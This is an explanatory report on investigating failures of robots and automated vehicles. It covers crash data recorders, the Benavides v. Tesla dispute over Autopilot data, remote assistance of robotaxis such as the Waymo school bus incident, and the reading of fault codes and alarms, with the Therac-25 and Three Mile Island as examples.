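Some triggers do not depend on the robot's interpretation. The recorder can save its buffer whenever someone presses the emergency stop or a separate "save" button. Engineers can also set the limits low and accept false alarms. A minute of video from eight cameras takes 300 MB, so ten false alarms a day would use 3 GB, compared with 432 GB for keeping all the video. Neither measure helps if nobody is nearby and no reading changes much, which is another reason to log the small data continuously.

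### Staged accidents

A British research project called RoboTIPS tested the ethical black box by staging accidents for volunteer investigators. Winfield describes a pilot in April 2022 that used the care-robot scenario and Pepper, a humanoid robot. Two investigators from Oxford examined the scene, interviewed the witnesses and read the log. They correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident, although the witnesses were not always reliable. RoboTIPS staged the full version in July 2022 and reports that its investigators were right again.

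The next exercise, in June 2023, concerned a girl who had become too attached to a toy robot dog before a software virus changed its behaviour. The team acted out only the investigation, for ethical and practical reasons. The investigators worked out why the dog had misbehaved by using the log and the witnesses' accounts.

The investigators of the exoskeleton accident in 2024 found its log hard to understand. They had no exoskeleton expert on the team, and wanted a tool that could plot trends or play the data back. They also thought they should have read the log before interviewing the witnesses, because they would have asked better questions. But they saw a risk in reading it first, since a log can be persuasive even though it records only part of what happened.

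The investigators identified the robot's role in all four exercises, which is encouraging. But the people who designed the recorder also devised the accidents, and the published accounts mention no second team that worked without the log, so it is unclear how much the log contributed. The team presented its findings at a conference in Paris in February 2025. The project's list of papers, *Publications and useful links*, includes one from that conference on using data recorders to investigate psychological harm.

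### The missing snapshot in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. While he bent down to look for his phone, the car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22 and standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla. Unlike a robotaxi, Autopilot requires a driver to stay in control, but the same dispute could arise over any robot that sends its logs to its manufacturer.

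The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how the recorder normally works. After a crash, the car's computer packs the relevant data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to Tesla. Tesla's system unpacks the file, spreads the contents across its servers, and indexes them by identifiers for the computer and the trip. Tesla can then produce a video of what the car detected and planned. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* reports that in this case the car uploaded the snapshot immediately after the crash, received an automatic confirmation, and then, as was standard practice, marked its own copy for deletion.

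Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which strongly favours the plaintiffs, quotes trial testimony from David Riso, the police investigator. Riso said a Tesla lawyer told him he did not need a subpoena and advised him what to write in his request. Tesla then sent him material including call logs and the owner's manual, but not the Autopilot data. In June 2019 he took the car's two main computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data were corrupted. The technician later stated under oath that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence against it. The plaintiffs' engineer, Alan Moore, testified that switching it on starts automatic processes, including software updates, which put the snapshot at risk.

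Starting in May 2023, the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data. Tesla found some video and diagnostic logs but said it had no snapshot. In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the computers from the police. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held, but a hacker advising the plaintiffs objected. That October he examined a copy of its memory instead. Within minutes he found the data, still marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received it five and a half years earlier.

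Tesla said it had searched its servers for both identifiers, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the file. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" and told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden the data, because they helped its case. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had known about the snapshot all along, had steered the police away from it and had tried to destroy it. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom ruled that the evidence of intent was insufficient, but she found Tesla negligent in failing to locate the data in time and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' related costs.

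Accounts conflict about what happened to the copy on Tesla's servers. Thadani and Siddiqui cite testimony from Tesla's Autopilot team that someone at the company had probably deleted it. Electrek reports that Tesla eventually produced the untouched file. Tesla (2025) said in its post-trial motion that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed the relevant data were neither deleted nor corrupted.

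The video made from the recovered data shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 miles an hour, that is 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact, so a recorder taking a reading every 2 seconds could have missed both detections. Electrek adds that the car's map marked the area as restricted for automatic steering, and that the log contained no alert telling McGee to take over. The plaintiffs argued that this showed the car had failed to warn him. Smith argued that the same video proved McGee could have reacted in time if he had been watching the road.

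In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, and the damages against it came to $243 million. The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Bloom let the verdict stand. Tesla maintains that the dispute about the data prejudiced the jury and was irrelevant to whether the car was defective. In November 2026 it was still urging an appeals court to overturn the verdict, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026).

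The plaintiffs were lucky that the police had kept the computers, the car had not yet overwritten the data, and someone outside Tesla knew how to decode the data. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access, and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. Judging by the file's name, the airbags seem to have triggered the snapshot. If the car had struck only the two pedestrians, the airbags might not have gone off, and there might have been no snapshot.

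### Securing the evidence

The right procedure varies from robot to robot, and even specialists can disagree about it. Logikcull's *ESI on Wheels* describes a lawsuit over a lorry crash in which the haulage company's representative said that merely moving the lorry would have overwritten its recorder. The company's own expert said that towing it with the engine off would not. By then the company had sold the lorry, and the data were gone. With that caution, these steps guard against the commonest losses:

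1. Help anyone who is hurt. Then photograph the robot, its screens and its indicator lights before anyone moves it.
2. Stop the robot from moving, but do not restart it. Check the manual before cutting the power. A continuous recorder that stays on will overwrite its oldest data, but switching it off erases anything held only in working memory.
3. Compare the robot's clock with a reliable one and write down the difference.
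4. Disconnect the robot from the network, so that nobody can update it or delete its data remotely. If it is still uploading, let it finish first, unless the buffer is about to overwrite the accident.
5. Take custody of the storage and have an independent specialist copy all of it, including areas marked for deletion, with equipment that can't write to the original. Calculate a cryptographic hash of the copy, so that anyone can later check that it hasn't changed.
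6. Ask the manufacturer and operator in writing to preserve the uploaded files, the server's records of what it received and deleted, the software version, and any recordings of remote assistance. A search for the file alone can fail, as Tesla's did.
7. Decode a copy with both sides present. If only the manufacturer's software can read it, ask for the raw values too, so that another expert can check the result.

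An operator can prepare for most of this before buying the robot by asking how long the buffer is, what a restart erases and who else can read the files.

### The privacy objection

Constant recording also captures people who are never involved in an accident. A care robot that followed the draft standard could store pictures and sound from its user's home, along with everything she asked it to do. An employer could use an exoskeleton's muscle readings to judge how hard each worker was trying. In the exoskeleton study, Winfield and colleagues say that continuous monitoring raises significant privacy concerns and requires strong data protection. Their draft standard doesn't limit how long records are stored or who may read them.

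A ring buffer helps protect privacy by soon erasing recordings of ordinary life, but the shorter it is, the more likely it is to erase the accident too. Setting a separate time limit for each kind of data eases this conflict, because pictures and sound usually reveal the most and take up the most space. A robot could keep joint and force readings for months and pictures for a day. Muscle readings are an exception, since they take up little space but reveal a lot about the wearer.

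Encryption can protect the recordings that are kept, especially if opening a file requires two keys, one held by the user and one by an independent body. Neither the employer nor the manufacturer could then browse them. This would not protect bystanders, who never agreed to be recorded. Blurring their faces would help, but it would also alter the images that an investigator needs to replay the robot's decision.

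Recorded data may also help the person being recorded, as the log helped Paul in Bristol. But it can be evidence against them too. In the Tesla case, the plaintiffs' lawyer said that the snapshot showed McGee's hands off the wheel. Users should at least know what the robot stores and have the same access to that data as the manufacturer. If a robot helps someone wash or dress, it may be better not to record pictures or sound, and to accept that some failures will remain unexplained.

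## Judging a fault from live video and status data

Logs help people investigate a failure later, but while the robot is still running, a remote observer has only a live feed. Most of the public evidence about diagnosing faults from a live feed comes from robotaxis. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that run driverless vehicles what their remote staff see and do, and all seven replied.

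### What a remote worker sees and may do

According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the company's remote assistance agents see live pictures from the exterior cameras and a 3D drawing of what the car has detected, and they can rewind the feeds. The pictures and the drawing are most useful together. If a cyclist appears in the picture but not in the drawing, the car has failed to detect the cyclist. If the cyclist appears in both and the car still pulls out, the fault is more likely in the planner. Zoox's staff can also see the car's planned next move, according to the company's letter to Markey. Motional's staff can see only outside the car, so they would miss trouble in the cabin.

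A Waymo car usually sends a remote agent a specific question, such as which lane a row of cones closes. In harder cases the agent can propose a path, which the car can accept or reject. The cars also request help when they could proceed without it, and often resolve the question before anyone replies.

The agent has not been watching the car before its request arrives. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. After each exchange the agent returns to a pool and takes a request from another car, so the agent always joins a scene partway through. Rewinding the feed helps but takes time, and Waymo's letter lists handling time as well as correctness among its measures of an agent's performance.

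In teleoperation, a remote person drives the vehicle. Tesla is the only one of the seven that allows this in ordinary service. According to its letter, operators first try smaller commands, such as a short nudge forwards or a reboot. If nothing else works, they may take direct control once the car has slowed to 2 mph or less, and then drive it at up to 10 mph. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, says its design makes remote steering and braking impossible. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph with fixed steering angles, but as of February 2026 had used it only in training.

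Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks the distinction between advising and driving is less clear than the companies suggest. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that someone who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, even without a steering wheel. The companies answer that the car checks any advice before acting on it.

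### Hold still, stop, move or send someone

If a robot car has already stopped and someone may be hurt, a remote worker has a strong case for leaving it where it is. Its exterior cameras give a poor view of what is underneath it, and it does no new damage while it stays still.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US federal accident investigator, gives a preliminary account of a collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. An empty Waymo was travelling at 17 mph when a 9-year-old ran out between stopped cars. The car braked, hit her, and stopped in its lane almost at once. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. An agent in Michigan called 911 and only later directed the car to the side of the road, where it waited for the police.

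Staying put can also cause harm. When a Waymo was in the way of police at a shooting in Austin, an officer had to move it himself. *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (Axios, 2026) reports that he needed about 30 seconds to get in and nearly another minute to disengage the automated system and drive the car into a garage. Waymo says the whole episode took under three minutes, which would still be a long delay for an ambulance.

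If the car is still moving, the worker also has to consider where it should stop. Stopping in the lane is quick but exposes the car to traffic from behind. Pulling over gets it out of the way but is dangerous if someone is beside or under it, as a pedestrian was under the Cruise robotaxi in 2023. Waymo says it designs its cars to pull over after a collision whether or not a person confirms the collision, a policy that suits minor collisions better than ones that trap a pedestrian.

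Moving a stopped car remotely makes sense when it is in a dangerous place, such as a lane of a fast road. Tesla justifies remote driving on the grounds that waiting for a recovery crew would leave the car exposed for longer. But the remote worker first needs to be fairly sure that the fault does not affect the steering, brakes or cameras. If the car stopped because a camera was dirty, the worker may be using that same camera to judge whether the road is clear.

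Sending someone to the car is the slowest option but gives the best view. Waymo and Motional have field staff who can go to a car that remote workers cannot free. Until they arrive, a police officer or passenger can look under the car in a few seconds if someone asks them to.

### The Austin school bus

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so state law required drivers in both directions to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened next, based on video evidence.

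An empty Waymo coming toward the bus was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo sent remote assistance a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed on the Waymo's side. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hit.

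The NTSB has established that sequence but not why the agent gave the wrong answer. In its account, it does not say what was on the agent's screen, how long the agent looked, or whether the lights and stop arms were visible in the feed. It also does not explain why the car, which had stopped for the bus by itself, accepted the answer. The account was still marked preliminary in September 2026. When the investigation opened in January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that it could take 12 to 14 months, so it could end in early 2027.

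Some explanations already look weaker than others. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the seven companies' replies, raises the possibility that a slow connection had given the agent an outdated picture. Waymo's median delay from its US centres is 150 milliseconds each way. Four cars had passed the stopped bus since the Waymo pulled up, so an ordinary delay could hardly have hidden the bus's signals, though a frozen picture could have. The report also raises the question of whether the agent had a US driving licence, but its finding about foreign licences concerns Waymo's staff overseas, and this agent was in Michigan.

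An observer at the roadside could also easily pick the wrong cause for this incident. Waymo had already recalled its software because cars were stopping for school buses and then setting off too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release in August 2025 had changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars classified themselves as blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way. Waymo installed a fix in every affected vehicle by 17 November. Film of an earlier case would look much like film of the January one, because in both the car stops, waits and then goes. In January, however, a person had told the car that there was no active school bus, and only the record of that exchange distinguishes the two causes.

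The violations continued after one cause was fixed. In November 2026 NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after the fix. Nobody has published how many of them involved a remote agent. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks how anyone outside a company can know that a fault is fixed when the company says so. A first step would be to count agents' wrong answers separately from software errors, since a software update may not prevent agents' mistakes.

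### What a yes-or-no question leaves out

The prompt in Austin combined two questions: whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. An agent could answer "No" for either reason, and the car could not distinguish between them. A reviewer has the same difficulty, which matters because the two mistakes need different fixes. If the agent missed the lights, the picture may have been too small or too dark, but if the agent did not recognise the bus, the problem may be training.

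The prompt also focused the agent on one object and left out whether children were crossing and whether it was legal to go. An agent who handles one short request after another has good reason to answer the question on the screen and move on. The NTSB does not say whether the agent could have replied "can't tell"; without that option, an agent with a poor view would have had to guess.

The car had its own evidence that the signals were on before the agent answered, or it would not have stopped. How far a "No" should lower its estimate depends on the strength of that evidence and on how often agents are wrong. Suppose the car estimates a 90% chance that the signals are on, and agents get 1 answer in 20 wrong. (Both numbers are invented, since Waymo publishes neither.) In 1,000 such encounters, the signals are on in 900, and agents wrongly answer "No" in 45 of them. The signals are off in the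 other 100, and agents correctly answer "No" in 95. So 45 of the 140 "No" answers are wrong, and a car that always followed the agent's answer would pass a loading bus in almost a third of the cases in which it was told it could go.

Waiting for the bus to finish does little harm by comparison, so a car in this position should need more than one "No" before it moves, perhaps a second agent's answer or a change in what its own cameras detect.

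Waymo says its cars can reject advice and refuse unsafe paths, and Markey's office thinks the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The safeguard may have worked as designed and still been useless here. A car can check a proposed path for obstacles, and the lane past the bus was apparently clear. It has much less to check an answer against when the answer concerns something it could not determine with confidence. On this point the incident supports Koopman, because the agent's answer set the car moving even though the agent never touched the controls.

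Better-worded questions would help. The car could send the agent separate questions about what kind of vehicle it has stopped for and whether any red light or stop arm is showing, with "can't tell" as an option for each. It could then stay stopped unless the answers clearly permit it to go. It could also show the agent the close-up that made it stop. Longer exchanges would need more staff, though, and would hold up traffic when the bus had finished loading.

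### Tesla's crashes under remote control

By October 2026, Tesla had reported five robotaxi crashes in which a remote operator was driving. It withheld its descriptions of the first two until May 2026. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces those descriptions. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) covers the third crash, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* summarises the last two.

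| Date and place | What the operator was doing | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Turning left from the side of the street after the car would not go forward | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | Driving straight on after a request for help with navigation | A barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | Recovering the car from a dead-end road | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
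| August 2026, Dallas | Moving forward between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | Driving down an alley between a pole and a large rubbish bin | The bin | 1 mph |

The damage was slight, and none of the accounts mentions an injury, but in all five collisions the operator hit a stationary object. Two happened at walking pace or less in tight gaps, where a driver has to judge distances of a few centimetres. The stump was hidden, and a driver in the car might have hit it too, but hitting the fence is harder to excuse.

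Tesla describes what the car did but says little about why. Delayed video, a blind spot, a misjudged turn or an unfamiliar steering control could each cause a car to hit a fence at 8 mph. To tell these causes apart, an investigator would need the video as it appeared on the operator's screen, with the time each frame arrived, and the operator's commands, with the time the car received each one. The car's camera recording would not be enough, because it shows what the operator would have seen with a perfect connection.

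In the first two crashes, Tesla also had a safety monitor in the car, who had asked for the operator's help. It is unclear from the descriptions whether the monitor warned the operator or tried to stop the car.

Electrek observes that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision. Companies file these reports only after a crash, so successful interventions don't appear in them.

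### Delay and the narrow view

Engineers studied these difficulties in rescue robots long before robotaxis. Burke, Murphy and colleagues (2004), in *Moonlight in Miami*, followed a 16-hour disaster drill in which rescue workers drove robots remotely. The operators spent more time working out the state of the robot and its surroundings than steering it. They found it hard to fit the robot's view into their picture of the site, and made up for this by talking to team members there. Yanco and Drury (2004), in *Where Am I?*, found that people driving a search robot through a test arena spent about 30% of their time only on getting their bearings. Cameras and screens have improved a great deal since then, but a teleoperator who takes over a stuck car still has to get oriented, often with traffic waiting behind.

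Delay adds to the problem. The figures below come from Markey's office, which collected some of them in follow-up correspondence.

| Company | Typical one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 | Not reported |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 from car to person, 80 back | Not reported |
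| Zoox | Not reported | 333 |
| Aurora | Not reported | Not reported |
| Tesla | Not reported | Not reported |

Tesla's missing figure matters most, because only its staff drive the cars remotely. Suppose an operator is driving at the permitted 10 mph (4.47 metres per second) when a child steps out. If the video and the brake command each take 0.25 seconds to arrive, and the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 8.9 metres in the 2 seconds before the brakes come on. Braking at 5 metres per second squared adds another 2 metres.

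Most of that distance comes from the person's reaction and the car's speed. Halving the network delay would save 1.1 metres, while halving the speed would save 4.5 metres before the brakes come on. At 2 mph the car would cover 1.8 metres in the same 2 seconds, which is still enough to reach someone lying just in front of the bumper. The calculation assumes that the car does nothing by itself. It may stop much sooner if its automatic braking stays active while a person drives.

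Delay also makes steering worse, because the remote driver corrects for where the car was a moment ago. A report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The report acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. A fixed limit may matter less there, because the car does its own braking and, according to Waymo, an answer takes seconds, most of which must be the agent's time to look and decide. In that time a pedestrian can walk into a path that was clear when the agent approved it, so the car has to check the path again when it moves, however fast the connection is.

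### What seven companies told a senator

One senator's office, not a Senate committee, ran the inquiry and argued for stricter rules in its report. The report's factual findings are still the fullest public account of this work.

Few of the companies gave staff numbers. Waymo gave the clearest figure, about 70 agents on duty, roughly half of them in the Philippines. Whether 70 is enough depends on how often the cars request help and how long each request takes to answer. If each request took 30 seconds of an agent's time, 70 agents could handle at most 8,400 an hour, or fewer than three per car for 3,000 cars. That might be ample on a normal day but far too few when a power cut knocks out traffic lights across a city. Zoox says it monitors staff workload and will take cars out of service if necessary.

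Motional trains its agents for about 60 days. Waymo certifies agents separately for each type of request, retrains them every six months and immediately withdraws certification after a mistake. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, day or night, while May Mobility's work 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. The letters don't include error rates, so they don't show whether the longer shifts lead to worse answers.

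The companies also differ in what they keep. Once a session ends, May Mobility does not store the raw data sent to the agent, but it does record agents' screens during their shifts. The screen recording may be more useful to an investigator than the raw data, because it shows what information the agent had.

All seven companies declined to say how often their vehicles need help. Several called the number commercially sensitive, and May Mobility added in its letter that companies count such sessions differently, so comparisons could mislead. Motional instead reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting round obstacles, but it doesn't show whether the total number of remote interactions fell.

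How to interpret Tesla's five crashes depends on how many times its operators took over the driving, and that number is missing. If they did so 500 times, they crashed once in every 100 attempts, and the company should probably stop using them to drive. If they did so 50,000 times, the rate was one in 10,000.

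## Interpreting alarms, fault codes and self-tests

Often a stopped robot gives a person only a fault code or a warning light. A fault code means that some quantity met a condition in a test an engineer wrote in advance, and a person still has to diagnose the cause. The code's label can also be wrong. Cruise's robotaxi, for example, wrongly classified its October 2023 collision as a side impact.

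### How a machine produces a code

The simplest test is a threshold, where the software raises a code if a reading stays beyond a limit for long enough. Suppose a motor in a robot arm must stay below 80°C. If the code appears, the motor may be hot or its temperature sensor may have drifted. If the sensor is stuck at 25°C, the code will never appear, however hot the motor gets. Adding a minimum limit would catch a broken wire that reads as −40°C, but neither limit can catch a wrong reading that falls between them.

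Comparing redundant sensors catches some of those wrong values. An arm might have one position sensor on the motor and another on the far side of the gearbox, and raise a code when they disagree by more than a set amount. With only two sensors, the comparison can't show which one is wrong, and both may be right if the gears have slipped. A third sensor allows a majority vote, but two sensors that share a power supply or a calibration error can both be wrong and outvote the correct one.

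A watchdog timer checks that a program is still running. The program has to reset the timer at regular intervals, and if it misses a reset, the timer restarts the computer or stops the robot. This detects a frozen program, but not one that resets the timer on time while calculating the wrong positions, or a frozen planner if a separate routine is still resetting the timer. A restart may also erase the memory that would have shown what the program was doing.

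In a built-in test, usually run at start-up, the machine applies a known input to one of its parts and checks the response. It might feed a small voltage into a force sensor's amplifier and check that the output is correct. This tests the amplifier, but a cracked sensing element could go undetected because nothing has pressed on the sensor. A start-up test will also miss a connector that loses contact only when the arm is warm and shaking.

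Any of these checks can itself break. People soon notice a check that raises false alarms, but they may not find out that one can no longer raise an alarm until they need it. Engineers therefore have to test each check by creating the fault on purpose, for instance by heating the temperature sensor past its limit.

### Malfunction 54

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) that treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. It gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The fullest account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), is based on lawsuits and regulators' files.

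On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, quickly corrected it and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the side of the machine listed this as "dose input 2", which the manuals did not explain. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose was either too high or too low. The reading on the screen suggested the dose was too low, since it showed 6 monitor units, the machine's measure of dose, out of the 202 she had requested. She pressed "P" to proceed, and the same code and low reading appeared again.

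The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting off the table when the beam came on a second time. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed 180. He died five months later. The software had not registered the quick correction, which left part of the machine set up for X-rays and part for electrons.

The low figure probably came from an instrument that had reached the top of its range. The machine measured dose with ion chambers, and a memo from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted that the software did not tell the operator when they were saturated. When the hospital's physicist recreated the fault, he first measured about 804 rads. He then realised that the ion chamber had saturated, adjusted his method and found that the dose was above 4,000 rads.

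The operator's decision to continue was reasonable, given her experience with the machine. It classed the event as a "treatment pause", its less serious kind of stop, which she could clear by pressing one key. Its earlier stops had never caused anything worse than delay. Leveson and Turner also cite a therapist at another clinic who reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The video and sound from the treatment room were both out that day, so the operator could not see or hear the patient.

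The Therac-25 operator would have had a reason to stop if the display had read "dose measurement off scale" and the machine had required a full reset. In November 1985, the Canadian regulator had asked the manufacturer, AECL, to make dose-rate malfunctions end the treatment. AECL instead cut the number of times an operator could press "P" to resume treatment from five to three.

### The light at Three Mile Island

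A display can also mislead even when it works as designed. In March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure and then failed to close. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the control-room light for the valve showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Other instruments gave signs of the problem, but over 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the commission found that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

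The light showed only a command, when the operators needed a measurement. Robots have many indicators of this kind. A "gripper closed" light, for example, may come on when the controller sends air to the fingers, whether or not they move. The gripper message in Sun and colleagues' drawer example was another. To check an indicator light, an engineer can ask whether it would still come on with the moving part disconnected. If it would, it shows a command.

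### False alarms and units that test as sound

Combat aircraft have some of the most elaborate self-diagnosis of any machine, but it can still work badly. A Pentagon test report of February 2024 found that the F-35 fighter's diagnostic system gave one false alarm an hour, when the requirement was one in 50 hours, according to Capaccio, in *Declassified Pentagon F-35 study details reliability, security woes for America's costliest weapon*. The programme had tried to fix this with a software filter meant to remove false alarms before they reached maintenance staff, which the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, described in its 2019 review.

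The filter kept falling behind because new software and new versions of hardware tend to produce new false alarms, and the filters lag behind the updates, according to the 2024 report quoted in POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions*. The same could easily happen to a robot that gets new software every few weeks. A filter can also hide a real fault, because a code that was false under the old software may be true under the new.

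When workshop technicians test a unit removed as faulty and find that it works, they record "no fault found". Hardeman, reporting for FlightGlobal on an airline meeting in September 1995, gives a no-fault-found rate of 38% for electronic units at British Airways. The airline put the cost at £34 million a year. Thai Airways reported a rate of more than 50%. The electronics have changed since then.

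A "no fault found" rate can include sound units removed after true alarms, so it differs from a false-alarm rate, though people sometimes use it as one. Aviation Today's *Special Report Avoiding NFF* (2005) describes mechanics who replace two units to be sure of curing one fault, so the aircraft can leave on time. If every alarm were true and mechanics always did this, half the units they removed would still test as sound.

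The unit may also have a fault that the bench test missed, such as a cracked joint that opens only under vibration. *The Right Stuff for Aging Electronics/Intermittence/No Fault Found* (2019) argues that if a device's "no fault found" rate rises as it ages, it most likely has a physical fault.

After the first overdose from the Therac-25 at Tyler, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. They suggested an electrical problem, but an outside firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later it fatally overdosed another patient. The operator remembered exactly what she had done, and she and the physicist eventually reproduced the code by editing the prescription as fast as she normally did. An AECL engineer who tried the next day could not reproduce it until the physicist told him the edits had to be made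 quickly.

An older model, the Therac-20, had the same software error, but separate protective circuits kept the beam off. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, its fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week when new students arrived, then stopped for months. The trips were true alarms, though they looked like an electrical nuisance. Because they coincided with new students using the machine, the school's physicist, Frank Borger, eventually connected them with the students' unusual ways of editing the settings.

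### What surgical robot reports can tell us

A surgical team may have to decide whether to trust a fault code while the patient is under anaesthetic. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, summarises an analysis by Alemzadeh and colleagues of 10,624 reports from the FDA's public database of malfunctions and injuries. The reports date from 2000 to 2013 and cover an estimated 1.75 million operations. System or software errors made up 5.0% of the reports, compared with 14.7% in which pieces of burnt or broken instruments fell into the patient. In 3.1% the team had to restart the system, and in 7.3% they finished the operation without the robot.

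More recent figures come from narrower sets of reports. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 546 events in reports on robotic hip replacements from 2017 to 2021, 304 of them hardware failures during surgery. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* used 4,568 reports from 2013 to 2023 and classed 2,084 of them, or 46%, as involving harm to the patient. In the older analysis, deaths and injuries made up about 14%. The increase doesn't show that the robot became more dangerous, because the newer study, which developed a program to sort reports, used its own definition of harm.

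Such reports can't give a failure rate unless we know how many failures go unreported. The older analysis works out to about 6 reports per 1,000 operations. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* examined the records of 295 operations with a different robot, the Senhance, and found malfunctions in 3.4%, or 34 per 1,000. The robots differ, and the definitions of malfunction probably do too, but the second rate is more than five times the first, which suggests that many malfunctions never reach the database.

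None of these analyses gives how often a fault code was right, the figure an operator would most like to have. If a false alarm makes a team restart the robot, the report will probably count as a malfunction like any other. DOT&E (2024) recommended automatic logging of software faults and resets for the F-35, which would suit surgical robots too because the count wouldn't depend on anyone deciding to report them.

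### Why most alarms for a rare fault are false

Suppose a robot develops a certain fault in one mission out of 1,000. Its built-in check detects the fault 99% of the time and gives a false alarm in 1% of the missions without it. In 100,000 missions, the check will detect 99 of the 100 faults and give 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 missions. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9%, will be real.

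A second check with the same accuracy would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms and only about 10 of the 999 false ones. This assumes that the two checks' errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely.

Now suppose both checks read the same sensor, and a loose connector on it causes half of each check's false alarms. The second check will repeat every false alarm the connector causes, so it adds little evidence.

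| Checks that must agree | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Two, independent | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Two, with half their false alarms from a shared sensor | 98 | 502 | 16% |

Requiring both checks to agree means missing 2 faults in 100 instead of 1, which may be too many if the fault can kill someone. In that case the robot should stop on the first alarm and use the second check to decide whether it can start again.

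An alarm with a 9% chance of being real still deserves attention, because it has made a fault 90 times as likely as the 0.1% chance before it sounded. The same alarm is more convincing when other evidence already points to a fault. If a part lying on the floor had already put the chance of a gripper fault at 10%, the alarm would raise it to 92%.

The number of checks matters as well as their quality. A robot with 100 independent checks, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per mission, would raise at least one false alarm in 63% of its fault-free missions. Its operators would soon learn to clear codes without reading them.

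Repeating a reading is the most common way to mistake one check for several. At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a Therac-25 stopped with the message "H-tilt" and displayed "no dose". The operator tried again four times, with the same result. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. If the instrument could not register the dose, the four repeated readings added no evidence that the patient had received none.

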